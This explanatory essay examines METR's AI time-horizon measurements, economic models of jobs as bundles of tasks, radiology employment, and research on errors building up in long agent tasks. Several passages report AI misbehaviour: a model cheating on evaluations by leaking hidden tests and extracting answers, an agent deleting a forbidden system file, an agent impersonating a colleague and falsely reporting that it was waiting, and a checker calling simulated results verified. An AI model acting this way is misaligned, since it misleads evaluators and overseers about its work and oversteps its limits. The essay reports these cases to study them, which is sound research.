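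The choice of curve can also make a model's 50% horizon shorter when the model performs better. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have been nine hours instead of twelve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and since the collection contained nothing longer than 30 hours, there was little data on long tasks to counter this effect. The 80% horizon would have almost doubled, to just over two hours. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

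In other runs, the model passes without doing the work. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In its interim submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

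METR normally counts such runs as failures, as Transformer explains in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, and this gives Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours, the technology news site eWeek reported in July 2026. That is nine times the length of the longest task in the collection, so the higher figure is extrapolated from the curve rather than measured. Counting the runs as failures seems the better rule, since a stolen answer is no evidence that the agent could have produced one. But it may be too strict, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. METR adds that the wording of the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

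The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the growth rate for this reason, and ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that grows with task length, however, would change the doubling time. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Cheating could also distort the trend, since some models cheat much more than others.

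### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's formula uses the logarithm of human time, so it assumes that every doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from two minutes to four or from ten hours to twenty. In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' pattern of successes and failures, then fitted a flexible curve to the relation between difficulty and human time.

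The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in this collection was hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian predicted success on groups of tasks they had held back, and did better than a version of METR's formula on all twelve of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

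None of this refutes the trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and the flat stretch lies far below the horizons of current models. They also used human times to estimate an ability score for each model, without converting the result back into minutes and hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the horizons on METR's chart, so the chart seems to track some general ability at software tasks quite well. But the conversion of that ability into minutes and hours, which makes people think of working days and jobs, is doubtful.

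Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight-line relation to hold for tasks longer than 30 hours. If a month-long project is not much harder for an AI than a week-long one, agents that can do the shorter project will soon manage the longer. But if difficulty rises steeply after the first week, the next doubling in the length of task agents can do could take much longer than the last. Only results on long tasks can settle this, and long tasks have the fewest measured human times.

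Length may also be a poor guide to difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite an attempt by METR to apply the method to questions about videos, where the time people needed had little to do with whether the AI succeeded. They also cite Mertens and co-authors, who found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. For judging jobs in general, this objection is more serious than the bend in the curve, because a rising time horizon can measure progress towards a job only if the longer parts of that job are also the harder ones.

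### What a long horizon means for jobs

METR's claims are narrower than many of the conclusions people draw from its chart. Kwa and colleagues predicted that, if their results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month within five years. Others have compared the chart to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip, and campaigners have used it to argue for slowing AI development. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review thought people had often misinterpreted the original because its measures were complicated.

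Cotra, who works at METR, reads the trend more carefully. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. When the estimate for Opus 4.6 came out at about 12 hours just weeks later, Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but did not take the 12-hour figure literally. That is a reasonable way to treat a noisy measurement with a strong trend, and it doesn't involve predicting when software engineers will lose their jobs.

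METR says that a horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. One reason is that the horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to the work, such as recent hires or freelance contractors. An employee who knows the project is much faster. Kwa and colleagues compared the two groups on a small set of changes to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If those ratios held generally, an eight-hour horizon would correspond to between 27 and 96 minutes of an experienced employee's work.

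Nearly all of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model could have a horizon of a hundred hours on one kind of task and six minutes on another, and a single job may well include both kinds of task.

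Finally, METR answers that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. Making the tasks longer does not make them messier. An evaluator could write a month-long task that still specifies everything in advance, leaves out colleagues and customers, and is scored by a program.

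## The case that a job is more than its tasks

A test scores each task separately, however long the tasks are, so judging competence at a whole job requires some way of combining the scores. Exposure studies add them up. Economists who treat a job as a bundle of dependent tasks argue that in much real work the qualities of the tasks multiply instead.

### Multiplying instead of adding

The rule comes from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer. The O-ring is the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although almost everything else on board was working. In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks, and each task has a quality q between 0 and 1. Leaving out capital and the size of the firm, output is proportional to

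Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

For the earlier job with ten tasks, one of which AI could not do, the weighted sum was 90%. The product is zero, and calculating it requires no weights.

Multiplying also gives a different result from averaging when AI is good at its tasks but not perfect. Suppose AI does each of the nine tasks correctly 95% of the time, and a person always does the tenth correctly. The average is 95.5%, but AI gets all nine of its tasks right only 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the time. That figure is 91% if AI's success rate on each task is 99%, and 39% if it is 90%. Going from 90% to 99% on each task raises the average by eight points and the product by more than fifty.

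The value of doing one task well now depends on how well the others are done. Say the person's own task succeeds half the time, and training raises that to 60%. The success rate for the whole job rises by nine percentage points if each of the AI's tasks succeeds 99% of the time, but by only four if each succeeds 90% of the time. In a 2015 passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, Autor used Kremer's model to illustrate the earlier point that computers make the remaining human work more valuable.

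The 63% figure assumes that the nine tasks fail independently. If they tend to fail together, for example because AI misreads an instruction that affects all of them, all nine could succeed as often as 95% of the time. If no two tasks ever failed on the same occasion, all nine would succeed 55% of the time. The figure also assumes that every task is essential and that nobody catches a mistake in time to fix it.

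Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that in most real work, doing one part badly spoils the whole, since nobody wants a cook who follows most of the recipe or a programmer whose code partly works. The argument is more convincing for cooking than for reception work. Some rules fall between multiplying task levels and averaging them. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) multiplies the outputs of different workers but takes the square root of the product of one worker's levels on two tasks. Levels of 0.9 and 0.4 then give 0.6, compared with 0.65 for the average and 0.36 for the plain product. Using a weighted sum assumes that tasks add up, but which rule fits a given job is an empirical question.

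### What workers do with the time they save

Gans and Goldfarb extend Kremer's rule by giving the worker a fixed number of hours. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spreads the same hours over fewer tasks and does each one better. They call this the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy.

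A made-up job with three essential tasks and a 30-hour week illustrates this. The quality of a task done by hand equals the hours the worker spends on it. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 15, and each machine costs as much as 2,600 units of output. Wages are the same in the first three rows, so the table leaves them out.

| Machines | Qualities of the three tasks | Output | Output minus cost of machines |
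|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10 × 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 15 × 15 × 15 | 3,375 | 775 |
| 2 | 15 × 15 × 30 | 6,750 | 1,550 |
| 3 | 15 × 15 × 15 | 3,375 | −4,425 |

One machine more than triples output but costs more than it adds, so a firm that tried one would conclude that the technology wasn't worth buying. Buying two would leave the firm 55% ahead, because the worker could then spend all thirty hours on a single task. Adoption can therefore happen in jumps even if the machines improve gradually, which is one of Gans and Goldfarb's main results.

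The worker in the third row is also harder to replace than before. A machine's 15 is more than the worker produces in ten hours but only half of what the worker produces in thirty, so automating the last task as well would halve output. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job. They also conclude that where tasks depend on one another in this way, exposure scores will overstate how many people AI displaces, because they add tasks up as if they were separate.

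The mechanism works only if workers can do a remaining task better with more time. Strategy may be one such task, but a receptionist left with only the angry visitors can't spend forty hours calming them if the work takes four. There must also be customers for the extra output. Gans accepts that if 90% of lawyers' work were automated, they might have less to do and firms might need fewer of them. Automation can also raise wages while eliminating jobs. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it.

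### Chains of steps that nobody checks

Multiplying success rates makes long stretches of AI work look hopeless, but in practice somebody checks the result and asks the AI to try again. Demirer and colleagues build their model around that check. They divide work into steps that follow a fixed order, with an O*NET task counting as one step, and allow three ways of doing each:

- A person does a manual step without AI.
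- AI does an augmented step, and a person checks the result.
- AI does an automated step and passes the result straight to its next step, so nobody looks at it.

One example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. The scientist might do the first and last steps by hand and ask AI for the report, leaving the AI to fetch and analyse the data. The three middle steps then form an AI chain, and the scientist reads only the report.

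A manual step costs the time it takes. An AI step on its own costs the time for one round of prompting and checking, divided by the AI's success rate q, because the worker repeats the round until the result is right. For a chain from step l to step r, the expected cost is

cost = (time for one check of step r) / (q_l × … × q_r)

The chain needs one check per attempt, however many steps it contains. Adding a step lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, but it saves the whole cost of doing or checking that step separately. As a result, a firm may give AI a step that people do better. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three steps in a row:

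| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and AI the third, at a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4.4, or 35.4. If AI does all three as a chain, the cost is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The chain fails about three times in four, but it costs less than half as much because each failure adds only one check of the last step. The cheaper arrangement therefore gives AI the second step, even though AI fails at that step 70% of the time.

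The result depends on two generous assumptions: that the worker can always tell from the final output that something went wrong earlier, and that each new attempt has a fresh chance of success. But a report built on the wrong data can look fine, and checking it properly may mean going back to the data. The example allows for a somewhat longer check, which could take nine units instead of four before the chain lost its advantage over assigning the steps separately. The second assumption is harder to defend, because GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and more retries don't help with those.

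The order of the steps matters as much as their difficulty. A workflow might have two easy steps and two hard steps of the kind in the table's second row. A person does each easy step in 8 units of time, while AI has a 70% success rate and its work takes 6 units to check. If easy and hard steps alternate, using AI on any single step or chain of steps takes longer than doing the same work by hand, so the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 units. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can chain them in 6 / (0.7 × 0.7), or 12.2 units instead of 16, and the total falls to 24.2. Both workflows would get the same exposure score.

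Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring in an earlier version of the paper, from February 2026. A lecturer does background reading and prepares slides and examples in one block, which AI can take on as a whole. A tutor does similar things between the student's questions, so delegating them is worth less.

### Looking for chains in the data

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the model. They combined O*NET's task lists for 872 occupations with human labels from 2023 showing which tasks are exposed to AI, and with Anthropic's published data on which tasks people bring to Claude. They counted a task as done with AI if it had usable Claude conversations, and 13% of tasks did. O*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order.

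Their second source avoids that problem. The American Productivity & Quality Center, a membership organisation, documents business processes such as procurement and order management in the order in which practitioners carry them out. This gave them 13,482 steps in 525 groups. The catalogue doesn't cover AI, so they gave each step the label of the most similar O*NET task. This marked only 4% of steps as done with AI.

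The first prediction is that AI steps come in unbroken runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than random reshuffling produced. But an average of 1.45 means that at least 55% of the runs in the occupations were single steps, which in the model always need a check.

AI is also more likely to do a step if it does the neighbouring steps. Among 10,708 tasks that resemble tasks in other occupations, AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before or just after. The difference shrank to between four and six points in comparisons within the same group of occupations or the same type of activity. After those adjustments, whether AI did tasks two places away made no clear difference. The business processes contained too few comparable steps for this test.

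The third prediction, which matters most for exposure scores, is that among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those where the steps are more scattered should use less AI. In the business processes, a one standard deviation increase in scatter was associated with a decrease of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. In the occupations, the estimates had the predicted sign but were too small to distinguish from zero. The February version had reported a substantial effect in the occupations, so support for the prediction now comes only from the business processes, which are the narrower source.

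GPT-5-mini's orderings are an obvious weak point. When Demirer and colleagues tried ten other prompts, two orderings put about 80% of task pairs in the same order on average (an agreement score of 0.6, where 1 means identical), and the findings barely changed. But a language model might well place similar tasks side by side, and similar tasks tend to be equally suited to AI, which would create runs without any chaining. The documented business processes partly address this problem for the first test but not the second.

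An O*NET list also mixes tasks done hourly with tasks done yearly. When the researchers kept only frequent tasks, AI runs were longer than the random average in eleven of twelve samples, but clearly longer in only four.

The Claude data raise a more basic doubt, because they show that people used AI for a task but not whether anyone checked the result before the next task began. Demirer and colleagues therefore treat automated and augmented steps alike in their main tests. When they count only tasks that users mostly delegated outright, the link between neighbouring tasks is weaker and often insignificant. They present all these results as associations, not causal effects. Tasks done with AI cluster somewhat more than they would by chance, which fits the model but also simpler explanations.

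### Weak and strong bundles

In the model, employers also have a reason to put unlike tasks into one job, because handing work from one person to another is costly. Professors wipe their own boards, although a university could pay somebody else much less to do it, because finding that person mid-lecture and explaining what to wipe would cost more than it saved. In a numerical example from Demirer and colleagues, splitting three tasks among three specialists costs 9 if handoffs are free, compared with 30 for one worker who does everything. With realistic handoff costs, the three specialists cost 18.5, and the cheapest arrangement, at 18, gives two of the tasks to the same person.

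AI could make jobs broader or narrower. It favours broad jobs by reducing the skill they require, but it can also favour narrow ones by making handovers easier, for instance by summarising what the last person did. The model does not predict which effect is larger.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) argues that AI's effect on a job depends largely on the cost of separating its tasks. In its model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone while the person keeps the other. If separating the tasks is cheap, the bundle is weak. AI takes over one task, the job narrows to the other, and employment falls unless lower prices bring in enough new demand. If separating them is expensive, the bundle is strong, and the person stays in charge of both tasks, with AI's help, and keeps a larger share of the revenue.

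The same three economists wrote the book *Messy Jobs* (2026), and Garicano summarises its argument in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Bundles are strong when nobody can predict which task comes next. A routine customer service call may become delicate halfway through, and a manager at a Chinese customer service firm told Wu that switching between AI and people would cost too much. Bundles are also strong when doing one task makes a worker better at another, or when two tasks produce a single result and nobody can tell which of them went wrong.

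The travel agent's job was a weak bundle. Searching for flights and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the agent, and employment is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The remaining agents sell planning and advice, and average weekly pay at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Frey and Osborne rated accountants' work 94% likely to be automatable, but there are still 1.6 million accountants and auditors. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 5% more of them by 2034, but 6% fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks. Silicon Continent attributes the difference to the accountant's strong bundle of interpreting tax law, signing audits and carrying the legal risk.

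These examples are persuasive, but it is easy to call the accountant's bundle strong once accountants have kept their jobs. The theory needs a way to measure a bundle's strength beforehand. Good research on which bundles will survive does not yet exist, according to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a July 2026 talk. There is at least one careful historical study. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines AT&T, the American telephone company, where connecting calls was tied to so many other activities that it slowed the replacement of operators by machines.

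### The radiologists who kept their jobs

Radiology is the usual example of a strong bundle. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or possibly ten.

Ten years later, the United States is short of radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the American College of Radiology calls the shortage a crisis and that some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts average pay in 2025 at $520,000, up 48% in a decade, and Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, gives $571,000. Hinton was more accurate about the technology, as the College lists more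 than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration.

On the bundle view, Hinton mistook one of a radiologist's tasks for the whole job. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases, and Works in Progress reports that they spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis. Garicano adds that these activities support each other, because a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better.

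But several other things could have kept radiologists employed. The population is ageing and needs more scans. AI tools that beat people on standard tests often do worse in hospitals, and regulators and insurers have been reluctant to approve or pay for AI that works alone. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* illustrates the legal limits with a random sample of AI radiology products, many of which patients may not legally use by themselves. If the law is what protects radiologists, their continued employment is little evidence that copywriters, who lack that protection, will keep their jobs.

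Sources disagree about how much radiologists use AI. Chicago Booth Review describes it as entrenched in medical imaging, while a researcher in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* calls its use in the US "surprisingly low" and mentions unclear workflows and liability among the reasons. If use is low, the last ten years provide little evidence about what happens to a job once AI does a large part of it.

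In 2025 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan knew of no identified task at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggested that the idea of a job as a bundle of tasks may be incomplete. Narayanan suspects that most people could not split their own job into tasks so that automating every task would automate the job, but that they find this plausible for jobs they know less well. The poor results in hospitals suggest a simpler explanation, that the tasks in the tests were easier than the tasks in the job.

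The best evidence on how AI changes the work comes from one hospital system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs while the hospitals introduced an AI tool. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Scans rose by 16%, the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients' death rates did not change.

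If the two volume figures cover the same scans, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading them in a given month. The others may have moved to different work, since the field has a shortage, so the drop is compatible with a strong bundle. The drop would look different in an occupation with no backlog.

Reading scans may also be easier to divide than the bundle view implies. According to the University of Illinois, researchers modelled a system in which AI screens all mammograms and refers the ambiguous or risky ones to radiologists. They calculated, without running a trial, that it would cost up to 30.1% less than the alternatives, even including possible lawsuits. The system splits the work by case instead of by task, and radiologists' talks with patients and advice to surgeons don't prevent that split.

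### When the last weak task improves

The models that explain why jobs have survived so far also imply that those jobs could disappear quickly. In the job with ten tasks, an AI that is 95% reliable on nine and useless on the tenth completes the whole job 0% of the time. If it reaches 95% on the tenth, it completes the whole job 60% of the time, while the weighted sum rises only from 85.5% to 95%.

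In the three-task job, the machines started at a quality of 15. At 32, the firm still does best with two machines and a person, and output is about thirty times what the person used to produce alone. At 33, the firm does better with three machines and no person, even before counting the wages it saves. Gans warns that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is hard to predict, because the worker's contribution and the firm's alternative to the worker improve at the same time.

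Chains also have thresholds, past which a small improvement in AI can save much more. In a two-step example, Demirer and colleagues raise the general quality of AI on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.5 the firm uses no AI, and the work costs 14. Between 0.5 and about 0.92 AI does only the easy step, and the cost falls slowly to 10.3. Above that AI does both steps in a chain, and the cost falls to 4 at a quality of 1, so more than half of the total saving comes in the last twelfth of the scale. For tutoring, where scattered steps discourage piecemeal use, the February version of the paper suggests that AI may come into use as a complete tutor once it can chain the whole session.

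A strong bundle therefore protects a job from AI that can do part of it, but much less from AI that can do all of it or that makes its tasks easier to separate. Garicano regards this separation as the real threat to workers, according to Markus' Academy, because if coordination gets easier, AI takes more of the tasks and leaves little of each job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that AI could change how tasks are grouped into jobs without automating any of them, just by reducing how much context is lost when work changes hands. The same paper shows that a protected bundle can save the senior job while eliminating the junior job that used to include the automated task.

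The last obstacle is accountability, which better models may not be able to remove. Silicon Continent argues that organisations need somebody they can sue, fire or blame, and that the institutions that make this possible for people took centuries to build. This requirement changes with laws and customs, and a test of AI's abilities would not detect it.

This makes the view hard to test with employment figures. Steady demand for radiologists in 2026 is consistent with their bundle protecting them for good, and also with AI being one improvement short of the threshold. To tell the two apart, an economist would need to know which task is the weakest, how good AI is at it and how fast it is improving. The models by Gans and Goldfarb and by Garicano and colleagues don't include measured values for any of these. Demirer and colleagues have data on where people use AI, but not on how often it succeeds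 or what checking and handovers cost. Gans asks for records of how workers spend their time before and after a firm adopts AI, and of how good the remaining work is. The models also rely on assumptions about whether errors also build up within a single long task and how real firms reorganise.

Repeating Demirer and colleagues' analysis on newer data would be informative and fairly easy. They used data on Claude that Anthropic published in 2025, before agents could finish tasks that take a person a week. In their model, chains lengthen as AI becomes more reliable, so if the average chain in newer data is still about one and a half steps long, something other than reliability is keeping them short.

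## Do errors build up over long work?

The product rule may also apply within a single long task, if failure at any step can ruin the task. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version of this idea to explain METR's results. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, however far it has got. A minute here means the work a person would do in a minute.

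### The half-life of an agent

Suppose a task consists of n equal pieces, and an agent completes each one with probability s, independently of the others. It must complete every piece to complete the task, so its success rate is sⁿ. Doubling the task's length squares that rate, to s²ⁿ, whatever the size of the pieces.

If the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, its success rate on tasks of length t is

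S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so Ord calls h the agent's half-life. It is the same quantity as METR's 50% time horizon. Setting S(t) equal to p and taking logarithms gives the length of task at which the agent succeeds with probability p:

t = h × ln(p) / ln(1/2)

For an agent with a half-life of 8 hours, this gives:

- an 80% success rate at 8 × 0.322, or about 2.6 hours
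- a 99% success rate at 8 × 0.0145 hours, or about 7 minutes
- a success rate of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, on tasks of 40 hours

An agent with an even chance of completing a day's work is therefore unlikely to complete a week's work. Its chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday is only one in four.

Models also take longer to become highly reliable at tasks of a given length. The 99% horizon reaches that length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord estimated this delay at about four years, when horizons were doubling every seven months. At the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in 2026, it would be a little under two years.

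### Where the data fit and where they don't

Ord fitted curves that assume a constant failure rate to METR's results for six agents. He judged that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, although they have one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a constant failure rate implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15.

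If the failure rate were constant, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that for most models it was only a quarter to a sixth. Agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant rate predicts. People differ from the prediction on long tasks, where they succeed more often than expected. In METR's data, they had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

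In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had added a second number, k, to the formula:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The estimates for agents hardly changed as models improved, because newer models had a lower failure rate throughout the task but a similar pattern of failure.

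The choice of curve matters a good deal for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. The three curves below all have a 50% horizon of 8 hours, and the last has the same slope as the earlier example of METR's method.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 7 minutes | 2.6 hours | 3% |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 25 seconds | 1.2 hours | 16% |
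| METR's logistic curve, β = 0.86 | 2.3 minutes | 1.6 hours | 20% |

At a 20% success rate, an employer who can recognise a good result could reasonably let the agent try a forty-hour task several times. At 3%, a success would take 32 attempts on average. The 99% column is not very trustworthy, since the human value of k implies that a person with an eight-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a third of a second. Ord also concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain, although much useful work needs that level of reliability.

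The failure rate may only appear to fall as a task goes on. Suppose an agent never fails at half of its tasks, and on the rest it has a constant failure rate that halves its chance of success with each hour of work. It will complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56% of three-hour tasks. The drop gets smaller each time, as if the agent made fewer mistakes once it had settled in, but its failure rate on any given task never changes.

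Because METR's curves can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proposes running each task twice. In its example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 62.5% of the time, the same rate as a single run of a two-hour task. If the failure rate within each task is constant, the two rates always match when the single-run task is exactly twice as long. The risk of failure rises during a task if the rates match at less than double the length, and falls if they match at more than double.

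The data for this test already existed because METR had run many tasks repeatedly. No model showed a clear match beyond double the length. For leading models the match typically came at 1.3 to 1.4 times the length, which suggests that risk rises during a task, as one would expect if errors pile up. But this result depends on which tasks are included. In the newer of METR's two data releases, nine of ten leading models showed a statistically clear rise, but none did when the analysis kept only tasks that METR had timed with people. The method also cannot distinguish errors that pile up from long tasks that are harder per minute, because METR never tested the same task at two lengths.

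### Making short tasks longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, started with short tasks that agents could do and made them longer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They lengthened some tasks by adding steps that no agent could skip, such as extra permission checks before changing a file. In other cases they joined several short tasks into one, which also creates new work. For example, stacking a second set of blocks may knock over the first.

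Tests of two models from 2025, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, covered more than 700 tasks and over 3,100 runs. In every setting, success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. Web agents broke down after very few additions, while agents working on operating systems and databases lasted longer.

Success rates fell most steeply with the robot arms. Over four levels of increasing length, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, then 26%, then 7%, and Claude's fell from 96% to 26%, then 11%, then 4%. If each level had added one more piece as hard as the first, and the pieces had failed independently, GPT-5-mini would still have succeeded 74% of the time at the fourth level.

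The evidence that long tasks fail more often than multiplying the success rates of their steps would predict is weaker than it looks. In the robot test, the model had to write its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so it couldn't notice or fix a mistake such as an arm dropping a block at the second step. The web and operating-system results have a different weakness. Wang and co-authors built those tasks from ones that GPT-5-mini had just solved. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so part of the first drop would have happened anyway.

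They also used a language model to sort the failures into seven types. Four types, which made up 72.5% of failures, arise while the agent works: missing a change in the environment, misunderstanding the instructions, planning badly, and building on its own earlier mistakes. The other three were false assumptions, running out of memory, and ignoring an instruction that was still in view. In one case of the last type, an agent told not to modify sensitive system files later wrote and ran a script that deleted one. The exact shares are uncertain, because two experts who labelled 40 of the failures had an agreement score of only 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

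The researchers doubt that better models alone will solve these problems and recommend better planning, checking and memory. They may be right, but a test of two models of similar age can't show whether better models would be enough.

### Where the fatal error comes in

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) at Villanova University studied 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require web research. Claude read each run in full and recorded where the fatal error entered, how it spread and what might have stopped it.

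The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible only after another 67% of the run. In 42% of runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact, a search result or a check that never took place. Misread or dropped information accounted for another 11%.

In one run from a different collection, for example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer.

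The agents often had the information they needed to correct their errors. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. One checking agent noted that a set of distances was "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error in any run. When a coordinating agent noticed that the work was stuck in a loop, it typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop.

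This does not show that agents rarely repair their mistakes. The study looked only at failed runs, and most runs in which an agent had fixed the fatal error would have succeeded and never entered the sample. It does indicate which checks might have helped:

| Check | Failures within its reach |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agents did not use | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits, agreed at the start | 67% |
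| Comparing beliefs with the actual environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping when work stalls | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

These figures are judgments about what a check could have detected, because nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state, a common way to recover from software faults, would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

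Some failures had little to do with errors building up. In one part of the data, a content filter at the model's provider shut down the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs. In 25 of those runs, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

### A year of running a vending machine

The tasks in these studies are difficult as well as long. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length by making every decision simple. An agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It orders snacks and drinks by email, stocks the machine, sets prices, collects the cash and pays a fee of $2 a day. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

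The best model in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. A person who tried the simulation once, for five hours, ended with $844. In its best run, Sonnet kept track of its bestsellers and worked out that sales rose at weekends. But its worst run ended with $476, and every model failed in some runs.

In its shortest run, Sonnet treated an order as delivered before the goods had arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. After ten days without sales, it wrongly concluded that the business had failed and announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it tried to contact the FBI. Checking the stock list would have exposed the original mistake.

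Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, filled up. This is consistent with *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, which points out that the length of a task, the size of the context window and the system's ability to keep information between steps can vary separately. The survey adds that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold.

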